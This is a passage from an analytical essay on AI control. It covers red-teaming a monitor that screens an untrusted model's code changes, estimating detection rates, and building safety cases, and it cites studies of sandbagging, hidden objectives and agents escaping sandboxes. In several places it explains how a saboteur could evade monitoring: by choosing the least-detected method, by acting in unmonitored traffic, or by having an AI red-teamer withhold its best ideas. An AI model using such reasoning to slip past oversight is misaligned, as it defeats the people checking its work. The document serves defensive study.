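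The library can use the examples to train the monitor, or only to calibrate its scores by changing how much each warning sign counts. It has to keep some attempts back for testing. If the red team wrote 30 variations on one idea and the library holds back five at random, the other 25 already cover the idea being tested. Holding back every variation on some ideas makes the test harder and more informative. The red team then attacks the updated monitor, and the cycle repeats as long as new attempts keep getting through and the library can pay for them.

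### What a few examples are worth

In the Gaussian example with 100 features and 20 reviews per 1,000 changes, the anomaly score caught 4 per cent of sabotage because it used no information about which feature sabotage shifts. Suppose the red team supplies ten harmful changes of the same kind as the saboteur's. Averaging each feature over the ten reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10, or 0.32, while the shifted feature still averages about 2. The shifted feature then has the highest average more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A monitor that watches this feature catches 48 per cent of the sabotage, the same share as with a correct guess about the saboteur, without reasoning about evasion.

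Adding examples of more kinds of sabotage covers more saboteurs, but all the kinds share one audit budget. The table assumes that the monitor flags a change when any feature covered by the examples is high enough, with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

| Features the examples cover | Detection if the saboteur shifts a covered feature | Detection if the saboteur shifts another feature |
|---|---|---|
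| 1 | 48% | 2% |
| 10 | 21% | 2% |
| All 100 | 8% | – |

Against a new strategy, the trained monitor does no better than random selection and slightly worse than the anomaly score. Real faults in code have more in common than independent features do, so training on real examples would probably help more against new strategies than it does here.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) had a different aim, but it gives some idea of how far training against a red team's findings generalises. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An automated red team got the models to confess, and the researchers trained them on corrected versions of those conversations. The models then confessed far less often, even on prompts that weren't used in training. But an AI investigator that could only chat with them still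 identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its runs. Some models flattered users or promoted themselves in ordinary answers, and training them not to confess didn't change that.

### How detectors age

Malware detection has the longest record of learning from examples of an adversary's work. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four standard detectors on the apps from 2013 and 2014. The table shows the results for the detector that missed the least malware.

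| Apps tested | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14, held back from training | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 64% | 1.3% |

The false-alarm rate fell while the detector was failing. A library that judged its monitor by how many harmless changes it flagged would have thought the monitor was improving. Only new harmful examples can reveal this kind of decay, so the library has to keep using a red team after deployment.

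The averages hide large differences between years, and the decline isn't always so steep. On an older collection of apps, Haque and colleagues found that the same type of detector missed 22 per cent of malware in the year after its training data, 48 per cent a year later and 45 per cent over the following four years. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of another detector, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.5 per cent on apps from 2017 to 61.5 per cent on those from 2021.

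*Moirae* is a system of AI agents that runs each app and interprets what it does, with no training on old samples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent, which is encouraging for a monitor built on a language model. But by 2021 it was catching only about 77 per cent of the malware, partly because some apps misbehave only under conditions that the test run didn't create. The language models may also have learned about malware from those years during training.

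Malware comes from thousands of authors who react to detectors, while the library faces one model whose weights stay the same until its developer replaces it. The detection rate of the library's monitor may therefore fall slowly for months and then drop sharply when a new model arrives. The library should repeat the red-team exercise before each replacement.

These experiments also show how to hold back examples for testing. *DRMD* (2025), another paper on malware detection, requires all training samples to predate the test samples, and the test samples to come from a single period and contain a realistic share of malware. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites earlier research in which ignoring time order or the real share of malware made detectors look better than they were. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of harmful and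 harmless apps, which doesn't distort the miss rate but would greatly exaggerate the share of alarms that are real.

*DRMD* rates a detector by its average performance over successive periods. If the library's monitor catches 70 per cent of new attempts in one quarter, 50 in the next and 30 in the one after, its score is the mean of 60 (the average of the first two quarters) and 40 (the average of the last two), or 50 per cent. This describes the monitor's performance over the three quarters better than the 70 per cent it achieved at launch.

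### What 300 caught attempts prove

Suppose the red team holds back 300 harmful changes and the monitor, at its usual false-alarm rate, flags every one. If the monitor's true miss rate were m, the chance of it flagging all 300 would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when m is 0.99 per cent, so the miss rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Medical researchers use a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If an event never happens in n cases, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* attributes the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. One miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

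The calculation treats the 300 attempts as independent draws from one source, but a red team's attempts rarely are. If they consist of ten ideas with 30 variations each, and all the variations of an idea pass or fail together, the library amounts to ten tests and the limit is 26 per cent. Even if the variations are independent, the limit for any one idea is 9.5 per cent, because only 30 attempts tested it. A saboteur that knows which idea works best will use it every time, so the limit for a single idea may matter more than that for the whole set.

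*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no harmful events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. Patients who take a drug after its trial will at least resemble those in the trial, but the untrusted model may choose a strategy because nobody has tried it. The 300 successes put no limit on the miss rate for that strategy.

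The library can at least estimate how much of its own red team's range of strategies it has seen. A standard method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next attempt will use a new strategy as the share of attempts so far whose strategy has appeared exactly once. If 30 of the 300 attempts each used a strategy that no other attempt did, the next attempt would have about a one in ten chance of using a new one.

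That share can be very high. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had AI models repeatedly try to break into the same deliberately vulnerable system. One model took 98 different paths in 100 runs. At least 96 of those paths appeared only once, so the method gives a chance of at least 96 per cent that the next run would take a new path. The result depends on how finely one distinguishes paths, and the estimate applies only to this attacker, not to a cleverer one.

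### Extending the restriction to the red team

The examples help the monitor only if someone has searched for ways to get past it. If the red team were itself forbidden to search, it could only copy faults already in the library's records and could not anticipate new ones.

Let r be the chance that the red team has found the method the saboteur uses, and p the chance that an unrestricted monitor would think of the method when the red team hadn't. The first row of the table of features gives detection rates of 48 per cent for a method the monitor has examples of and 2 per cent for any other. At those rates, a restricted monitor with an unrestricted red team catches 48r + 2(1 − r) per cent of the sabotage. Allowing the monitor to reason about evasion would raise the detection rate by 46p(1 − r) percentage points. Restricting both the monitor and the red team would lower it by 46r points if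 the red team then found no new methods.

With r at 60 per cent and p at 20 per cent, the monitor catches 29.6 per cent. Lifting its restriction would raise that by 3.7 points, while restricting the red team would lower it by 27.6. Restricting the red team has the larger effect whenever r is greater than p/(1 + p), which is true for any monitor, however capable, if the red team finds the saboteur's method more than half of the time.

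A poor red team reverses the result. If r is only 10 per cent, lifting the monitor's restriction adds 8.3 points and restricting the red team subtracts 4.6. The value of p could also be higher than the monitor's modest ability suggests, because the monitor sees the actual change, while the red team had to imagine it months earlier for a task that might not have existed yet.

For most libraries, r is likely to be well above p. A trusted monitor is a fairly weak model that spends seconds on each change, while a red team can include the best programmers available, spend weeks on one idea and test it against a copy of the monitor. So a developer who wants to restrict the monitor can probably do so without losing much, provided the rule applies only to the monitor.

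### Red-teamers that hold back

The value of r also depends on whether the red team is at least as inventive as the untrusted model. The obvious way to match the untrusted model's inventiveness is to use an equally capable model, perhaps even a separate copy of it, as a red-teamer. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists red-teaming among the safety-critical jobs that AI companies increasingly give to AI models even though the results are hard to verify. A misaligned red-teamer could report its weaker ideas and withhold the best ones.

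Finke and colleagues built a test model that behaves much like this when it looks for security flaws in code. The model it was based on found 71 per cent of the difficult flaws, compared with 8 per cent for a weaker model that stood in for the human overseer. When given a simple request, the test model reported none of the difficult flaws but still reported 92.5 per cent of the easy ones. In its private reasoning, it identified the difficult flaws about as often as the original model did in its own.

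The library might check an AI red-teamer by giving it an old monitor whose weaknesses people already know. A model like this one would report them and pass the check, because it withholds only weaknesses the overseer would miss.

Training can often recover ability that a model withholds. Researchers usually study this with password-locked models, trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, so that they know the model's true ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often worked too but was somewhat less reliable. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed the internal activity of 11 such models and recovered between 94 and 101 per cent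 of the gap between withheld and honest performance. However, which change worked depended on how the researchers had made the model underperform, and nobody would have that information about a model that had started underperforming by itself.

Reinforcement learning is particularly weak here because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built models that withheld their ability on biology and coding tasks, and some of them resisted reinforcement learning. Supervised training, which shows the model good answers to copy, recovered the ability within 10 steps on the main biology test and within about 100 on the coding tasks. The coding examples came from a much smaller model, which suggests that the model supplying the answers doesn't have to be as capable as the one being trained.

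Other results are less reassuring. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), two password-locked models reached only 18 to 39 per cent accuracy after supervised training, but 51 to 58 per cent when given five worked examples in the prompt. Finke and colleagues designed their test model to resist training as well. It reported 3 per cent of the difficult flaws after 64 steps of training on unrelated conversations and 40 per cent after 512 steps, but with more training its answers became incoherent. The same 64 steps reduced the original, honest model's rate from 71 to 32 per cent, so training can damage the ability it is meant to reveal.

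Another problem is that nobody can show a red-teamer an evasion that nobody has found. The library can train its red-teamer on evasions that weaker red-teamers invented and hope that the effect carries over to better evasions. It can also use reinforcement learning, since a program can check whether a change does harm and gets a low score, but it would then be relying on the method that Jang and colleagues' models resisted.

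### Testing the people who look

Researchers can test detection by having one team plant a problem and another look for it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to secretly pursue whatever it believed automated graders would score highly. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained, and three found the aim. The fourth had neither the training data nor the model's weights, which supports giving a red team generous access.

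Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports later attempts at the same problem by AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent, about the chance that at least one of four independent attempts would succeed (1 − 0.87⁴ is 43 per cent). Anthropic had used this problem while developing the agents, so they may do worse on others.

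UK AISI ran a harder test of whether people can detect a model that underperforms on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and gave some of the others odd but harmless habits. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the two, under rules that a referee enforced. The blue team judged only one of the five models correctly, and the only model it recommended as fit for deployment was one of the two that underperformed on purpose.

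The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and raised its score to two out of five. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full ability of one underperforming model, and tests after the game showed it would have done the same for the other. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train away possible underperformance without waiting to detect it.

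The most worrying detail for the library's red-teamer is that one model underperformed on only one type of task, and training it on other types didn't help. Practicing old evasions may likewise fail to get the red-teamer to produce new ones. Ten models, counting an earlier trial, and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. All the tasks also had clear answers, which inventing evasions does not.

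Saboteurs that don't hide are much easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent question three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who read the agent's reports and some of the transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged almost all the incriminating transcripts individually, but averaging obscured this evidence.

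The library can use this design by having its red team add harmful changes, along with some odd but harmless ones, to an ordinary week's work on a copy of the system, without revealing to the programmers or the monitor which changes are harmful. This would measure both whether the monitor flags sabotage and whether the programmers recognise it when a flagged change reaches them.

### Human, AI and mixed red teams

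Human red-teamers are the easiest to trust, but they are slow. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) says manual testing takes skilled people and considerable time, and can be inconsistent or miss some kinds of attack. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones on most challenges, especially those that rewarded systematic search. People sometimes did better on challenges that called for creativity or a new approach.

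This suggests that people should propose new ideas and AI models should produce many variations on each. The variations also help to train the monitor, but they add few independent tests. *AuditBench* also found that variety helps. The investigator's success rate rose from 35.5 to 58 per cent when it could use a second model to generate varied prompts, while access to the target's internals helped less.

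Variety of attacks is a better basis for choosing AI red-teamers than a high success rate. In the repeated break-in experiment, the most reliable model succeeded fully in 85 per cent of its runs, while the one that took 98 different paths succeeded in only 56 per cent. The second would probably teach the library's monitor more. Models from several developers would also be less likely than models from one to share blind spots or withhold the same ideas.

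An AI red-teamer needs to be isolated, because a successful one produces a list of the monitor's blind spots, which is information the untrusted model lacks. It should work offline on a copy of the system and keep no memory between sessions. It should send its evasion attempts only to an archive that the untrusted model can't read and that nobody uses to train later untrusted models.

An isolated red-teamer can still hold back. The attempts it submits are useful anyway, because a programmer can run each one and confirm that it does harm and gets a low score. But if the red-teamer stops submitting new attempts, the library can't tell whether the monitor has improved or the red-teamer is holding some back.

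## Judging a safety argument that rests on the monitor

Once the red team has finished, the library must decide whether to let the untrusted model keep maintaining its software. It needs an argument that leads from the test results to a claim about harm, in steps an outsider can check, because a detection rate alone isn't enough to decide. In its sketches of safety cases for AI, Anthropic said a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible, but it wanted a clear argument, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

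### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety arguments a developer can make into four categories. The developer can argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried (inability), that the measures around the model would stop it (control), or that the model could do the harm but won't (trustworthiness). The fourth category, deference, means relying on the judgement of credible AI advisers, which Clymer and colleagues reserve for a time when AI systems are much more powerful.

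The library can't argue that the model is unable to cause harm, because a model that can repair the password check can also break it. Nor can it argue that the model is trustworthy, since it calls the model untrusted. Its safety argument therefore has to rest on control, and the monitor is the main part of that control.

Clymer and colleagues also outline how developers could combine arguments, and the library will probably have to do so. Its trust in the monitor already rests on an argument from inability. Evidence that the untrusted model behaves well, even if it isn't proof, lowers the chance that the model will ever make a real attempt.

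### The premises and what would defeat them

Written out for the library, the control argument has five premises:

1. The library has listed the serious harms that the model could do through its work.
2. The red team is at least as able as the model at getting harmful changes past the monitor.
3. The detection rate measured against the red team holds in use.
4. A programmer reviews each flagged change before it can do harm.
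5. When a programmer finds sabotage, the library acts on it.

If all five hold, the library can calculate the risk of undetected harm and compare it with a limit that it set beforehand.

The list of harms might include leaked records, corrupted loan histories and a hidden fault left for a later model to use. The list would be well supported if people who know the system independently drew up a second one and it added nothing new. A single incident outside the list would defeat the premise. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they answer for. If they draw it too narrowly, the argument will miss some risks. A library that drew the boundary around its live software would leave out the backups, even if the model also manages them. The restriction hardly matters here, because people write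 the list before deployment, and the list is about damage.

Showing that the red team is good enough is harder, because a saboteur can choose its method. Suppose the red team tries ten methods equally often, and the monitor catches nine of them 40 per cent of the time and the last one only 10 per cent of the time. The average is 37 per cent, but a model that finds the best method is caught only 10 per cent of the time. So the library needs results for each method, and some evidence that the team found the best one available to the model. It could have the team and the untrusted model both attack an old monitor and compare their success, though the model might hold back. The premise fails if an AI red-teamer is withholding ideas, if a more capable version of the model arrives, or if a real attempt uses a method that isn't in the archive. The restriction doesn't weaken this premise unless it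 also covers the red team.

A detection rate measured in testing holds in use only if the monitor sees the same kind of work, from the same model, everywhere that the model can act. The red team could test this by adding new harmful changes each quarter to a copy of that quarter's work. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged work is another check. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, OpenAI further reviews a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes its first screening.

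A 5 per cent sample of the library's 980 unflagged changes a week is 49 changes, more than double its audit budget. If one change in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 52 per cent of those, the sample would include a missed harmful change about once every 385 weeks, or seven years. Such a sample can reveal a common failure in a monitor, but it is far too small to find rare sabotage.

The restriction weakens this premise more than any other. It lowers the detection rate, which the library can at least measure. It also makes that rate depend more on the methods in the red team's examples, and nobody can measure how well the monitor will detect other methods.

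Evidence that review is timely would include a log of how long reviews take and tests with planted changes that show how often programmers recognise sabotage when they open it. The premise would fail if reviews were backlogged or if harm happened faster than people can read. The library avoids the second problem by holding back flagged changes, but a developer whose model acts on live systems often can't do this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, after which staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. An hour could therefore pass before anyone stops the activity. A restricted monitor also raises more false alarms for each real one, which gives reviewers more reason to stop reading carefully.

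Whether people act on what the monitor catches depends on the organisation, and the restriction doesn't affect this. The library should write down in advance who can stop the model and on what grounds, and then record whether people follow the rule. The premise fails if someone confirms a serious problem and the model carries on working. OpenAI's staff came close to this in June, when they let the test behind the Hugging Face breach continue.

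### How much the detection rate changes the risk

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model attempts serious harm. In the Gaussian example, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detection rate is 37 per cent with a correct guess about the saboteur and 2 per cent in the worst case for a restricted monitor. If the harm takes n separate acts and a single catch stops the model, the risk of undetected harm is 0.1 × (1 − D)ⁿ, where D is the detection rate.

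| Separate acts needed | Risk at 37% detection | Risk at 2% detection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 9.8% | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 4.0% | 9.6% | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 8.0 points |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 6.7% | 6.7 points |
| 50 | practically 0% | 3.6% | 3.6 points |

For a single irreversible act, neither monitor is enough. The better one removes a little over a third of the risk and the worse one almost none. To cut the risk to 1 per cent, the library would need a detection rate of 90 per cent. Even if it guessed correctly about the saboteur, it would have to review about 236 of every 1,000 changes to reach that rate, nearly 12 times its audit budget.

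The restriction adds much more risk when the harm takes several acts. With five acts, the risk is 1 per cent with the better monitor and 9 per cent with the worse one. The difference is greatest at about seven acts and then shrinks, because even a poor monitor will catch something if it gets enough chances. At the library's actual budget of 20 reviews per 1,000 changes, the detection rates are 48 per cent for the better monitor and 4 per cent for the worse one, and the risks for five acts are 0.4 and 8.2 per cent.

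If the better monitor catches either all five acts or none, the risk returns to 6.3 per cent. The saboteur's choice of method matters nearly as much. If the saboteur uses the method that the monitor catches only 10 per cent of the time, the risk is 9.0 per cent for one act and 5.9 per cent for five, even though the average detection rate in the test was 37 per cent.

Gaps in the monitor's coverage and failures in the human response also reduce the share of harmful acts stopped, and their effects multiply. Suppose the monitor sees only 75 per cent of the model's work, programmers recognise 80 per cent of the harmful changes they open, and the library acts on 90 per cent of what they find. The product is 0.54, so with a detection rate of 37 per cent, only 20 per cent of harmful acts are stopped. The risk for five acts rises from 1.0 to 3.3 per cent with the better monitor, but only from 9.0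 to 9.5 per cent with the worse one. Careful review and quick responses are therefore worthwhile mainly when the monitor detects enough harmful acts for people to respond to.

The 10 per cent is an assumption, and every figure in the table scales with it. In a strict control argument it would be 100 per cent, because calling a model untrusted means assuming that it will try. The risk for a single act would then be 63 per cent with the better monitor and 98 per cent with the worse one, and few people would accept a safety case with either figure.

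### Whether the gaps are fatal

Defenders of a restricted monitor can say that a strong red team has already covered the monitor's blind spots. Critics answer that a red team covers only the evasion methods someone imagined.

Their disagreement comes down to one number, u, the chance that the saboteur uses a method that the red team never found. Suppose the monitor catches 37 per cent of attempts by known methods and 2 per cent of attempts by any other. With the same 10 per cent chance of an attempt, the risk for harm that takes five acts is

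0.1 × [(1 − u) × 0.63⁵ + u × 0.98⁵].

This is 1.0 per cent if u is zero, 1.8 per cent if u is 10 per cent, and 4.2 per cent if u is 40 per cent. When u is 10 per cent, half of the 1.8 per cent comes from methods nobody imagined. The critics are right that the library can't learn u from a clean red-team result. But it couldn't learn u by lifting the restriction either, and a weak monitor will seldom find what a good red team missed.

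Critics can also object that the argument is logically unsound. It depends on the red team being at least as capable as the model, nobody can establish this for a model that may be hiding its ability, and a conclusion drawn from a false premise proves nothing. Defenders can reply that no industry holds safety cases to that standard. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) require a safety case to show only that a system is *acceptably* safe in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. An engineer can defend a claim of acceptable safety while admitting some chance of being wrong.

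Long's article contains the best answer to this. Safety engineers usually make claims only about intended use under stated conditions, not about adversarial use. An untrusted model may search for a gap that the engineers failed to consider, which a hazard such as a flood does not do. Long doubts that the engineers' methods carry over to advanced AI until researchers know more about how intelligent agents work. The objection is strong where one undetected act would be irreparable. It is weaker if the claim for the library is narrower, for instance that it would catch repeated attempts by any of the listed methods, with a separate, pessimistic figure for everything else.

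A second argument for the defence is that a single catch can lead the developer to withdraw the model everywhere. If 100 libraries use the same model and each faces one attempt, a monitor that catches 2 per cent of attempts has an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one. Critics reply that about 98 libraries have suffered the harm by then. If all the attempts use the same method against the same monitor, they may also pass together, and the chance of a catch falls towards 2 per cent.

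The value of a monitor also depends on what the library can infer when the monitor catches nothing. Suppose a saboteur would make one attempt a week, and five weeks pass without a catch. The probability that the model is a saboteur then falls from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent with the better monitor, but only to 9.1 per cent with the worse one.

Those who accept Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle have a more basic objection. They think measures that oppose an AI should only ever be a fallback, so a developer's safety case shouldn't rest mainly on the monitor. The arithmetic partly supports them. If better training lowered the chance of an attempt from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the risk of a single harmful act would be just under 1 per cent even with the worse monitor, compared with 6.3 per cent for the better monitor without that training. The defenders reply that the library can't be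 sure the training worked, since a model that had learned to hide its aims might pass the same tests, and that the monitor is there for that case. Both points can be true, and together they suggest keeping the monitor but putting more effort into the model's character.

### How developers argue now

Leading developers rest their safety arguments on more than the monitor. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published under the February version of its safety policy, Anthropic begins its argument about sabotage with claims about the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argues that it found no dangerous, consistently pursued goals in the model, that the model isn't good enough at deception to have invalidated this finding, and that the model has limited ability to reason without writing the reasoning down. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, these are arguments from trustworthiness and inability. Anthropic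 then adds monitoring and security to the argument, and rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic's best evidence is for the premise that someone has listed the harms. Anthropic goes through eight pathways to harm, including deliberately weak work on safety research, hidden faults that would help a future misaligned model, poisoned training data and manipulation of government decisions. It says it would change its assessment, and consider serious harm of this kind highly plausible, if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do. The likelihood would still depend on the models' goals and on how closely people monitored them.

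The evidence about the monitor itself is weaker. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that covered the risk report Anthropic published in August, roughly half of the text that passes through Anthropic's agent tools reaches the monitor. A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 records a week to researchers, who read them by hand. This supports the claim that people review what the monitor flags, but the detection rate can't hold everywhere because the monitor doesn't receive all of the text. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks testing the system, which is some evidence for the premise about the red team, though three weeks is short compared with the time a deployed model has.

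Anthropic left its monitoring system's specific weaknesses out of the public version to keep them out of search engines and training data. As a result, most readers can't check this part of the argument and have to rely on outside reviewers. The library should treat its archive of successful evasions in much the same way.

METR has filled that role several times. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered an earlier argument, about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic also applied to future models within a stated scope. Extending an argument this way saves work, but a new model is the change most likely to make the premises about the red team and the detection rate false. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage argument for Opus 4.6, drawing on its own measurements of the model's abilities and on evidence that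 Anthropic hadn't published. Outside review isn't automatic. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but hadn't.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

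Several of OpenAI's guidelines match the library's premises. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists a live monitor that catches as much as possible, records that nobody can alter, and attacks on the test environment by versions of the model still in training. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, each with a veto, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. These rules show what OpenAI intends to do about review and action, but not whether staff follow them. The guidelines also cover only training, while the library's question is about deployment.

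In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that full implementation would be a vast improvement on current practice but wasn't sure it would be enough. The article also discusses OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and a tendency to exceed its instructions. The cancellation is evidence that a bad finding can lead OpenAI to act even when doing so hurts the company. But the finding came from tests before release, and a company may find it easier to delay a product than to shut down one that customers already use.

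An incident in September supports the premises about review and action more directly. A model in training found a way onto the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, that a person began investigating three minutes later, and that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. This response was much better than the one in June, but it is a single case and doesn't show whether the monitor missed other attempts.

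A replay of the July incident showed that OpenAI's upgraded system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. This is good evidence that OpenAI has closed a known gap, but weak evidence about gaps it hasn't found yet. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes testing the company's monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic and using red teams. To judge the premise about the detection rate, a reader needs the results for each evasion method at a fixed number of reviews, because a high average can hide one method that nearly always works.

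Coverage is a weak point for OpenAI too. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR estimated in October that 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, and it had not checked OpenAI's claim to have fixed the flaws METR found. If a saboteur could tell which traffic was exempt, it could act only there, and a high detection rate on the rest would not help.

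By November, OpenAI was describing the monitor as one safeguard among several. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out four layers of protection and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's aims, and more on alignment and built-in controls after deployment. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the internet or contact other agents from inside the isolated systems. This is the best support in these documents for a red team as able as the model, but it concerns containment, and a model that can't break out of an isolated system may still be able to write a fault that a reviewer overlooks.

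Neither company appears to work under a similar restriction. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's AI reviewer looks for signs of deception and attempts to manipulate evaluations, which requires at least some idea of how a model might mislead its overseers. The companies' evidence is therefore of little use for predicting how well a restricted monitor would perform in the same role.

Governments and rival developers may soon ask for this kind of argument more often. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress in AI has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, though the institute doesn't intend to impose requirements. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend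 on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI chose that test because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. If so, a developer has to measure the detection rate again for each new model, against a red team that has improved as much as the model has.
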